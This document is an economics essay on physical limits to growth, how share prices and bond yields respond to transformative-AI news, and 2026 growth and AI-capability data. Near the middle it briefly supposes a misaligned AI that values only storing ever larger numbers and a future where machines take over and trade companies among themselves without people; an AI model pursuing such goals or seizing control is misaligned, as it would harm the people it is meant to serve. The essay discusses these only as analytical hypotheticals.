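Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, repeated Hanson's calculation with slower growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Some readers found this obviously impossible. Others answered that creativity can raise the quality of life without using more material.

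Karnofsky addresses their objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He accepts that one person could in principle have an experience worth 10^71 times everything the world now produces in a year. But people would then have to value it enough to accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If the galaxy held one person for every atom and all of them took the gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they all died.

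Karnofsky then tries to imagine the most valuable galaxy possible. Suppose, implausibly, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a whole year of world output. Suppose also that every atom in the galaxy were a person having a year in which every second was that good. Growth of 2% a year would reach this total in about 9,000 years. (He gets 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better still.

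Karnofsky says he didn't intend this argument as a mathematical proof, and he openly assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is really valuable. Real GDP can grow by 2% without that being true. In Horii's example, one new good every 20 years keeps real GDP growing by 2% a year. After 8,200 years, people would have 410 new goods and real GDP would have risen by the same factor of 3 × 10^70, but nobody would need more than a modest number of extra atoms or be 10^70 times as happy. The number of atoms therefore limits physical output and, when combined with the gambles, how good life can get. It doesn't put the same limit on real GDP, which could keep rising until people ran out of new goods worth having.

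### The cube of time

*Limits To Growth* treats the galaxy as a fixed stock of matter. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, ask how fast a civilisation could add to its stock. If it expands in all directions at the speed of light *c*, and each unit of space contains matter of density *ρ*, then after *t* years it can have reached at most

(4 ÷ 3) × π*c*³*ρt*³

A quantity proportional to *t*³, where *t* is time in years, grows at a rate of 3 ÷ *t*. The rate is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.003% after a hundred thousand. Any constant growth rate, however low, eventually exceeds this rate.

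Getting more value from each kilogram of matter wouldn't sustain growth for long. At 2% a year, output would grow 10^860-fold in 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim imagine immediately turning the whole mass of the Milky Way into about 4 × 10^40 people, each producing $10^100 of value a year. The average return over the 100,000 years would still be only 0.3% a year.

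They argue that value in the broadest sense is also finite. They define valuing one thing above another as being disposed to choose it over the other. A finite region of space can be in only finitely many states, and a physical brain can rank only finitely many outcomes, so the best outcome is a finite number of steps above the worst.

Finite values can produce the same choices as infinite ones, which addresses the obvious objection that some things seem infinitely better than others. Suppose someone would never give up a banana for any number of blueberries. If the Milky Way has room for at most *M* blueberries, we can value each blueberry at 1 and a banana at *M* + 1, so that one banana is worth more than all the blueberries that could ever exist. Sandberg and Manheim think the same method works for people who put human life above all material goods.

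If our current physics is roughly right, this argument rules out infinite value, but the limit it sets is far too high to matter for economic growth. They calculate that the galaxy could store about 10^134 bits, enough to write down a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. Something growing at 2% a year would take more than 10^135 years to reach a number that long. Counting the steps in a ranking also doesn't show how much better each step is than the last, and measuring that still requires something like Hanson's dice.

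A limit based on counting atoms may also be too low. Nick Szabo, on the blog Unenumerated, suggests that an advanced civilisation might store information in photons instead. If it could convert all the Sun's protons and neutrons into photons, which may be impossible, they could hold about 10^97 bits, or about 10^40 for every atom. At 2% growth, an extra factor of 10^40 would last only about 4,700 years, and Szabo agrees that using photons would only delay the limit.

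Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, considers whether value depends on how many ways matter can be arranged, a number so large that even a Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. Vinding replies that people pay for the actual state of things. Someone who streams a song wants that song, and the number of other songs the same file could have held is worth nothing to them. This is right about any single moment, but new goods keep arriving, and each is a new arrangement. The number of possible arrangements therefore affects how long novelty could last, though most of them would be worthless.

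All these limits assume that nobody finds a way around known physics. Innovation has proved confident predictions of limits wrong before, but those predictions were mostly about food or particular resources, and Vinding considers physical laws a much safer basis for predicting limits. Sandberg and Manheim add that revolutions in physics have tended to tighten the limits on what is possible. Relativity, for example, ruled out speeds that Newton's theory allowed.

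### Food, energy and air

In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) derives a much earlier limit from energy use rather than from how good a life can be. He starts with energy use growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, which is close to the historical rate. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. At that rate, the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. Energy use on Earth therefore has to level off.

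Murphy argues that the economy can't keep growing forever without more energy. Suppose half of the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing, and the total still grows tenfold every century. The physical part falls to 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would become almost free, which Murphy finds ludicrous, since people can't live without them and the supply is limited. One person could buy all of it and then raise the price. Murphy concludes that the physical share must stop falling somewhere. If it couldn't fall below 25%, for instance, the economy would double once more and then stop growing.

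Murphy had tried out the argument on an economist at a dinner, and he reconstructed their conversation in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, on his blog Do the Math. The economist eventually agreed that energy could never fall below about 1% of GDP. Murphy took this to mean that the other 99% could not keep growing once energy use stopped growing.

Hanson accepts that exponential growth must end, but in *Murphy on Growth Limits* he shows that this reasoning fails. He uses a standard formula,

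*U* = *E*^*a* × *N*^(1−*a*)

where *E* is energy, *N* is everything else, and *a* is now energy's share of spending, which stays the same however large *N* becomes. If energy takes 10% of spending and its supply is fixed, while everything else grows by 3% a year, the total grows by 0.9 × 3%, or 2.7%. A minimum share for energy slows growth a little but doesn't stop it. Murphy in effect measures the economy by how much energy it could buy, and that amount does have a ceiling.

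For growth to stop, energy's share of spending would have to keep rising. This happens if the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else is below 1, meaning that other things are poor substitutes for energy. If energy starts at 10% of spending, an infinite supply of everything else would then multiply output by 10 at an elasticity of 0.5, and by only 2.7 at 0.3. Murphy's conclusion could therefore be right even though his argument is wrong, but it would depend on this elasticity, which he doesn't estimate.

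The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, answered the point about necessities with the example of air. Nobody can live without air and the supply is finite, yet it is free. Anyone who tried to buy it all would drive up the price and would probably lose money reselling it. But air is free because there is far more of it than people need. Energy would become that cheap only if the capped supply comfortably exceeded what people wanted to use.

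Murphy also objected to virtual worlds, arguing that some people would always prefer real flowers and real rain. Smith and Hanson both reply that this doesn't stop average growth. If a hundred people refuse to enter the virtual world and everyone inside gets steadily better off, the average still rises.

Murphy and Smith end up closer than their tone suggests. Murphy concedes in an epilogue that the quality of life might keep improving for thousands of years with a fixed supply of energy, but he doubts that it could improve by 2% a year. Smith thinks growth will stop because people will satisfy themselves, probably by changing their own desires.

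### How long a burst could last

None of these limits prevents growth from accelerating first. Karnofsky considers an explosion more likely than a gradual slowdown, since it would continue the long-run pattern. A civilisation that worked out what people value, and how to arrange matter to provide it, might get close to the maximum quickly instead of growing towards it at 2% a year for millennia.

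The table shows how long it would take to reach three milestones at different growth rates. The first two result columns assume that energy use grows as fast as output, and the last uses Karnofsky's rule of one present-day world economy per atom.

| Growth | All the sunlight that reaches Earth | The Sun's entire output | One world economy per atom in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 400 years | 1,300 years | 7,000 years |
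| 30% a year | 35 years | 120 years | 610 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years | 230 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 year | 4 years | 19 years |

The last column sets the limit far too high, because nobody could travel more than 230 light years in 230 years, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. The first column isn't a firm limit either, since industry could move into space or produce more with each unit of energy. A growth explosion could end at almost any time between these dates, because nobody knows how much value a given amount of energy or matter can provide.

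Smith complains that economists don't base their advice on what will happen in 400 years, so a limit that distant is irrelevant to them. That is reasonable at today's growth rates, but if the economy doubled every year, someone born when that growth began might live to see the limit.

Vinding applies the same reasoning to Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every couple of weeks, and concludes that growth would fall to nearly zero within a century or two. Vinding also cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that if computer performance kept doubling every two years, it would reach the limits of physics within 250 years. Vinding thinks the fastest growth in history may already be over, since the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and grows by about 3% now. But the physical limits don't support this, because they are equally compatible with a peak growth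 rate a thousand times higher.

Living standards could stay high after an economy reaches its limit, as Hanson told a reader on Overcoming Bias. But he thinks that once the economy grows more slowly than the population can, average income falls unless people choose to have fewer children.

### Minds built to want more

Hanson's gambles depend on what humans would risk, and he allows that other creatures could have stronger preferences. In *The Age of Em*, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he restricts the claim to "value gains of human-like psychologies". Some minds might care so much about tiny differences between virtual worlds that they would take almost any risk for another million years of searching.

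Sandberg and Manheim mention one such mind, a misaligned AI that cares only about storing the largest possible number in its own memory. If its utility equals that number, each extra bit of memory doubles its utility, and one more bit every 18 years gives 4% annual growth. The AI would accept Hanson's later gamble, risking half its utility for a one-in-two-billion chance of 30 more bits. As long as its memory kept expanding with the cube of time, its utility would grow faster than any exponential.

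So a redesigned mind can escape the gamble, at least until it runs out of memory. But its utility figures only describe which risks it would take. They don't show that it gets more out of its existence than a person does, or even that it experiences anything. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that anyone would accept the size of a stored number as a measure of value.

The AI's preferences would also do little for the economy, because it can spend only what it owns, however badly it wants another bit. If it had a trillion bits of memory and bought one more, its utility would double, but the quantity of memory counted in GDP would rise by a ten-billionth of one percent. Engineers who could build such a mind could presumably also build one that was delighted with what it already had, which is the kind of change Smith expects people to make to themselves.

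## What market prices reveal about future value

Hanson's gambles were imaginary, but investors bet real money on the future every day. A share is a claim on income, so its price depends on what the company will pay out and how much people will want the money when it arrives. Psychology also moves prices a great deal, and hope has no physical limit, but that alone doesn't mean prices could keep rising through a singularity whatever happened to output.

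### A claim on future income

Suppose a share pays a dividend of $5 a year forever. Investors who require a return of 5% will pay $100 for it. If they come to accept 4%, they will pay $125. The price has risen by a quarter, although the company produces the same amount as before.

The value of the whole stock market can also change when shareholders receive a different share of income. If profits rise from 10% to 20% of an economy's income and investors value each dollar of profit as before, the market doubles in value while output stays the same. This can't continue for long, since profits can't exceed total income. GDP excludes such gains, as it does a rise in the price of a painting or a plot of land.

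Most dividends grow. If a dividend *D* grows at a rate *g* and investors require a return *r*, the dividend due in *t* years is worth *D* × e^(−(*r* − *g*)*t*) today. Adding up all future dividends gives the share price *P*:

*P* ÷ *D* = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*)

For a fixed *r*, faster growth raises the price. But under Hanson's rule for investment, *r* rises with growth too. Economists usually write that rule as

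*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *ρ* and *θ* replace Hanson's *p* (impatience) and *a* (how quickly extra consumption loses its value). If dividends and consumption grow at the same rate, combining the two formulas gives

*P* ÷ *D* = 1 ÷ (*ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*g*)

If *ρ* = 1% and *θ* = 2, investors require a 5% return when growth is 2%, and shares cost 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 times their dividends. When growth is 30%, investors require a 61% return, and shares cost 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3 times their dividends.

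| Growth | Price ÷ dividend if *θ* = 2 | If *θ* = 1 | If *θ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 100 | 125 |
| 5% | 17 | 100 | 200 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | no finite price |
| 30% | 3 | 100 | no finite price |

When *θ* is 2, doubling everyone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. A dividend that doubles over the same period is worth half as much to its owner as before. When *θ* is 1, the value of a dollar halves, which exactly cancels the growth in the dividend. When *θ* is below 1, the dividend grows faster than the value of a dollar falls. "No finite price" means the value of distant dividends never shrinks, so the total has no limit. No real market could reach that point, because physical limits prevent such growth from continuing forever.

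With *θ* at 2, share prices would fall by about 90% on news that growth was about to jump permanently from 2% to 30%. Prices would then rise by 30% a year along with dividends, but would take about nine years to regain their old level. Even if the jump were ten years away, the price-dividend ratio would fall immediately from 33 to 11.

Economists disagree about *θ*. According to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, studies of the whole economy often put it above 1, while studies of asset prices typically put it below 1. One estimate they cite, from people's choice of mortgages, implies a value of 10. (They use 1 ÷ *θ* instead, and at one point they state the condition for falling share prices the wrong way round, but their example agrees with the table.)

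New goods could also keep extra money valuable, as in Trammell's models. Investors would then have no reason to require a higher return when growth sped up. If they still required 5%, raising dividend growth from 2% to 4% would raise the price-dividend ratio from 33 to 100. People's tastes can therefore push share prices up or down.

### Interest rates as a sign of transformation

Because share prices are ambiguous, Chow and colleagues prefer long-term real interest rates, meaning the return on safe loans after inflation. People who expect to be much richer save less, which pushes these rates up. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, growth of 1% implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. People who expect extinction also have little reason to save, so interest rates would rise before either a boom or a catastrophe.

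In the online post that became this paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Researchers tested the link between growth and interest rates using data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real interest rates were on average about half a point higher. Changes in expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the changes in interest rates, so a small rise in rates is weak evidence about AI. But if the same relationship held for growth of 30%, which is far outside the data, interest rates would rise by about 15 points.

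Taken literally, this estimate puts *θ* at about 0.5, which would mean that faster growth raises share prices relative to dividends. But Chow and colleagues put little trust in the exact figure, and errors in measuring expected growth would tend to make it too low.

The rule also has exceptions. If AI might make people either much richer or much poorer, they may save more as a precaution. And if people care only about how much they have compared with others, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.

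Unequal gains could also let interest rates fall while growth speeds up. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors require to hold shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. If dividends also grew by 11% a year, shares would cost no more than about 11 times their dividends, so low interest rates don't guarantee high share prices.

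### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies the effect of AI news on US government bonds. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

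To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The fall from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after was larger than chance would easily explain. The evidence was weaker over 30 days each way, and that result could have been chance once they allowed for having tested many bonds. Much of the fall came before the release, perhaps because some outside experts had early access to the models.

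They then divided the releases by how forecasts on the website Metaculus changed. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. Andrews and Farboodi also found falling yields in the first version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 releases fit that result, which makes it less likely to have been a fluke.

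In the simplest model, with *θ* at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

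Investors becoming less worried about extinction cannot by itself explain the change in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should affect their prices equally. But ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones.

AI may lower bond yields by making rich people richer, if they save much of the gain in safe bonds. Faster growth might also lower yields by making it easier for the US government to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall after companies release models they keep under their own control, but rise after releases of models anyone can download. This would fit an explanation based on who receives the gains, though it doesn't prove it.

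*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. This rate rose overall during the first half of the 2020s, but in the days around AI news it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on which of four estimates is used. The AI news therefore doesn't seem to have caused the rise.

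Investors evidently react to AI news, but in the opposite direction to what the simple theory predicts before a growth explosion. Either they don't expect explosive growth soon, or they expect most of the gains to go to people who don't determine bond prices. Share prices don't settle the matter, because Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response in the S&P 500 or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia.

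### Shares as insurance

High prices for AI companies could even reflect fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote from economist Chen's outline, treats AI shares as insurance against losing one's livelihood to AI. In its main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share. The household therefore consumes 25% less and values an extra dollar about three times as much as before.

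In a singularity, dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by only a fifth. AI shares therefore act as insurance, paying best when households most need the money. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, investors will pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of dividends from AI companies as from other companies. The chance of extinction reduces this premium, because investors gain nothing from the dividends if they die.

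The doubling depends on Chen's choice of numbers, but the reasoning is sound. People may buy expensive fire insurance without expecting to be better off after a fire. In the same way, the price of AI shares could rise because investors became more worried about their jobs, even if their forecasts of output stayed the same.

### How far psychology moves prices

Small changes in expected dividend growth have large effects on share prices. If investors require a 5% annual return and expect dividends to grow by 2% a year indefinitely, they pay about 33 times the annual dividend. If they expect 2.5% growth, they pay 40 times, a fifth more. If they expect only 1.5%, they pay about 29 times.

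In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to Be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981), the economist Robert Shiller tested whether investors had good reasons for changes in share prices. He calculated what American shares would have been worth in each year since 1871 to someone who knew all the dividends companies would later pay. That value moved fairly smoothly, because dividends did. Actual prices swung about 5 to 13 times as much as news about dividends could explain.

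Terry Marsh and Robert Merton (1986) objected in *Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests for the Rationality of Stock Market Prices* that managers deliberately smooth dividends, so steady dividends may hide large changes in a company's prospects. Other economists think the return investors require varies a lot, for instance because investors become more afraid of risk in a recession. Even on that view, prices move for reasons other than news about future output.

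Psychology can't make share prices rise faster than dividends and incomes forever. Suppose prices rose by 10% a year while dividends and incomes rose by 3%. After a century, a share that had cost 33 times its annual dividend would cost about 24,000 times its annual dividend. Buyers would earn almost nothing in dividends and would have to rely on selling the share for even more. Eventually nobody would have enough income to buy it.

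An AI company's share price can also fall while its business is booming, if investors begin to doubt that its customers' spending will pay off. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. They argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Nvidia's revenue comes largely from other companies' spending on AI, so it can double even if those companies never earn their money back.

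If investors came to expect that outcome, Nvidia's shares could fall even while its sales were rising and the technology was improving. The price alone wouldn't show whether the fall came from a change of mood or a sensible revision of forecasts.

### If the owners do not survive

In an essay for the Hoover Institution (2008), the investor Peter Thiel argued that investors can't profit from predicting the end of their world. They miss good opportunities if they prepare for a catastrophe that never comes, and their money is worthless if it does come. A fund manager may therefore act as if catastrophe were impossible, so markets can look calm even when the danger is great.

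Thiel imagines a share that will be worth $100 if the world economy holds together and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of it holding together is one in ten, the share should in theory cost $10. But it will be worth $100 in every future in which investors survive, so they might pay any price up to that amount. Very high share prices could then be a sign of danger, because people see no other future worth betting on. Insurers that cover global catastrophes are in a similar position. If their customers and shareholders survive, the insurers have probably kept much of the premium, whether or not they judged the risk correctly.

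The argument correctly describes how investors choose between assets but leaves out their choice between saving and spending. A bond that promises $100 would also be worthless after the catastrophe, so the share should cost as much as the bond. But people who believed in the danger would have good reason to spend now, and they would pay only about $10 for either. Prices would leave out the risk only if investors disregarded it when deciding how much to save. Anyone who took the risk seriously could profit only by borrowing and spending before the catastrophe, and lenders limit how much a person can borrow.

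In the price formula, a yearly chance of extinction works like extra impatience. With *θ* at 2 and growth at 2%, a 3% yearly chance lowers the price of shares from 33 times their dividends to 17. It also raises interest rates by 3 percentage points, as Chow and colleagues would expect. A disaster that people survive can lower interest rates instead, because people who fear being poor later save more if they expect safe bonds to keep paying.

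Shareholders could also lose their property without any disaster. Chow and colleagues suggest that a government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI, or that the company might have promised to give away its largest profits. If shareholders faced a 3% yearly chance of losing everything this way, share prices would fall as much as they would with the same chance of extinction, even though output might not fall and the public might be better off. The most valuable company might also never sell shares to the public, in which case stock indexes would not reflect its success.

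If machines took over and traded companies with one another, those companies might reach enormous prices in whatever the machines used as money. Today's share prices would include none of that value, because no present shareholder or heir would receive it. A human investor would therefore value a future in which machines build a galaxy-wide economy without people the same as one in which they build nothing.

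## What growth and welfare data show so far

Growth statistics measure what has already happened, unlike share prices and bond yields, which reflect what investors expect. By late 2026, these statistics cover several years of very rapid AI progress. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, the economy has grown at a fairly ordinary pace over those years.

### Nordhaus's six tests

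*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, lists Nordhaus's six proposed signs that an economy is getting close to an economic singularity.

| Sign | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace labour | Otherwise scarce workers limit what extra machines can add |
| Productivity growth rises | Better machines get more output from the same inputs |
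| Capital's share of income rises | Income moves from workers to the owners of machines |
| Capital rises relative to output, perhaps faster and faster | The economy fills up with machines |
| Information technology makes up more of all capital | It is the kind of capital that improves fastest |
| More productivity growth is missing from the national accounts | New technology may bring benefits that statisticians don't record |

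In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus concluded that the economic singularity was "not near". *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, takes this to mean not before 2100. In the most direct test, productivity growth was slowing, though it should rise if a singularity is approaching. Capital's share of income would also have to approach 100%, but an increase in that share is weaker evidence because it can also happen when companies face less competition.

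### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford lab now tracks 12 indicators of its own and updates them monthly. It kept three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. It left out the ease of replacing labour and the missing productivity growth because regular estimates of either are hard to find.

The lab also left out the ratio of capital to output, which could move in either direction. In the earlier example of an improving robot economy, robots per unit of output fell from 2 in the first year to just under 1 in the fifth, while growth rose from 15% to 42%. An economy could therefore fail a test based on this ratio even during a growth explosion.

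The latest reading is from 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continued |
| Software and research as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Long upward trend continued |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but within its historical range |
| Computers and related equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
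| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Electricity generation | Mild | Growing slightly faster than usual |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
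| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Energy consumption | Neutral | Growing at about its usual rate |

To grade an indicator, the lab measures its trend and its usual fluctuations up to 2019. It then simulates many alternative histories in which the trend stopped in 2010 and only the fluctuations continued. If the latest one-year average is higher than in 95% of these histories, the lab counts it as strong evidence of a transformation. An average between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence, and one in the bottom fifth is evidence against a transformation.

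An indicator can therefore get the top grade by rising as steadily as it did before 2010, and both indicators graded strong have done so. The lab deliberately treats a persistent trend as evidence. That makes sense for a transformation that builds up over decades, but a steady trend doesn't show that anything has sped up. If all 12 indicators had really been flat since 2010, two or three would probably still have scored mild or strong by chance. Six did, although several of those measure much the same thing. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

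The two supply-chain indicators are the most directly relevant to the idea of robots building robots. They estimate the share of each dollar spent on a product that eventually goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software, both at the final producer and at all of its suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product and all its inputs without human labour, but the share in electronics isn't rising.

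### Growth and AI progress in late 2026

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
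|---|---|---|
| Task length of the best public AI models | Up to 27 hours | About 1 hour in March 2025 |
| US real GDP, third quarter | 4.3% annual rate | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| US output per hour, third quarter, change on the year | 2.4% | 2.2% average since 1947 |
| Workers' share of US business output, third quarter | 52.7% | Lowest since records began in 1947 |

The GDP figure is from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and the last two rows are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The productivity figure is a revision published on 8 December and is a little higher than the first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

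AI progress also seems to be accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment that found the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up.

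Growth of 4.3% is high for the United States, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, and it was revised up to 4.3% mainly because of new data on investment and consumer spending. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate of 2.9% for the following quarter.

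Spending on AI also raises GDP before anyone benefits from it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that American companies' purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of this hardware was imported, and imports don't count towards GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $40 million. Carpinelli and colleagues expect services sold by the new data centres to add to GDP on a scale similar to the investment. Those sales would be a better sign of lasting change, because customers would be paying to use the machines.

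Productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but only roughly the average since 1947. In manufacturing, where machines that build machines would presumably show up first, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the past year.

The fall in workers' share of income is consistent with automation. Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.4% but real hourly pay rose by only 0.7%, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%. These figures can't show whether machines replaced workers or companies charged more relative to their costs. The difference matters a great deal for future growth because companies can add many more machines but can't keep widening their profit margins for long.

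### Kurzweil's record

FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a think-tank post, examines a 2001 passage in which Kurzweil wrote that the economy "wants" to grow by more than 3.5% a year and could safely do so. Between 2002 and 2024, American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil's wording was vague enough that this might not count as a failed forecast. But he also wrote that long-term growth would "continue at a double exponential rate", which did not happen.

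In a 2024 book, Kurzweil conceded that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. His main explanation is that GDP leaves out most of the value of information products. When MIT bought a computer for $3.1 million in 1963, the full price counted toward GDP. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, but it adds only a few hundred dollars.

Kurzweil also tries to estimate the missing value from the time people spend on free services. In 2020 about 186 million American adults used social media, and they spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook, or 213 hours a year. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that time comes to about $287 billion. The same method gives more than $1 trillion for all social media in 2019.

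The $1 trillion estimate probably overstates the benefit, since many users would otherwise have watched television and enjoyed it nearly as much. Even if the estimate is right, social media took about 15 years to reach that size, so the benefit grew by roughly $70 billion a year, less than half a percent of GDP. Adding that to the growth figures would not make them show growth accelerating.

Better entertainment can reduce output. FAI cites research by Mark Aguiar and colleagues suggesting that improvements in video games led young men to work less. The games may have been worth more to them than the wages they gave up, but only the lost output would show up in GDP.

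Other forecasts are still open. According to FAI, Elon Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and thought triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and found that even one quarter at 10% would be far outside the normal range. A quarter at 5% would not be far outside it, so the 4.3% growth in late 2026 is no evidence that a new era of growth has begun.

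### Why growth still looks ordinary

One explanation is that companies take a long time to learn how to use a new technology. Economists call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a month, and managers assign ten employees to redesign the firm's work around AI. Output falls to 90 units for the same hours. The redesign is an investment, but national accounts mostly leave out this kind of investment, so measured productivity drops by a tenth. When the ten employees return to their usual jobs, the new methods raise output to 120. Measured productivity then rises by a third from its low point, although the real improvement over the original 100 units is a fifth.

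The history of computers gives this explanation some support. As FAI notes, the information technology of the 1970s and 1980s had little visible effect on growth until the 1990s at the earliest. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects the same delay for AI until companies stop using it mainly to cut costs and start building with it. But the computer boom faded, so this precedent suggests that growth would rise temporarily rather than keep accelerating.

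Bottlenecks are a second explanation, and there is quite good evidence for them from AI itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested AI systems on work that calls for judgment. When the systems designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, many other tasks could still hold output back.

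*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The chart-based estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. So part of the gap between technology and growth may be a gap between test results and useful work. The speed of improvement on the tests looks reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

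Spending patterns also fit the bottleneck explanation. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) observes that for decades people have bought more computing at about the rate its price fell, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. Computing can add more to growth each year only if that share rises or computing grows even faster. Quiggin thinks AI is somewhat more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than to take over the economy, but considers the question open.

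The remaining explanation is that the statistics miss the gains. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports the economist Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. Statisticians have always missed some benefits, so mismeasurement could hide an acceleration only if the error grew. For example, if true growth rose from 3% to 6% while measured growth stayed at 2%, the yearly error would have grown from 1 percentage point to 4.

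Later data could help to separate the three.

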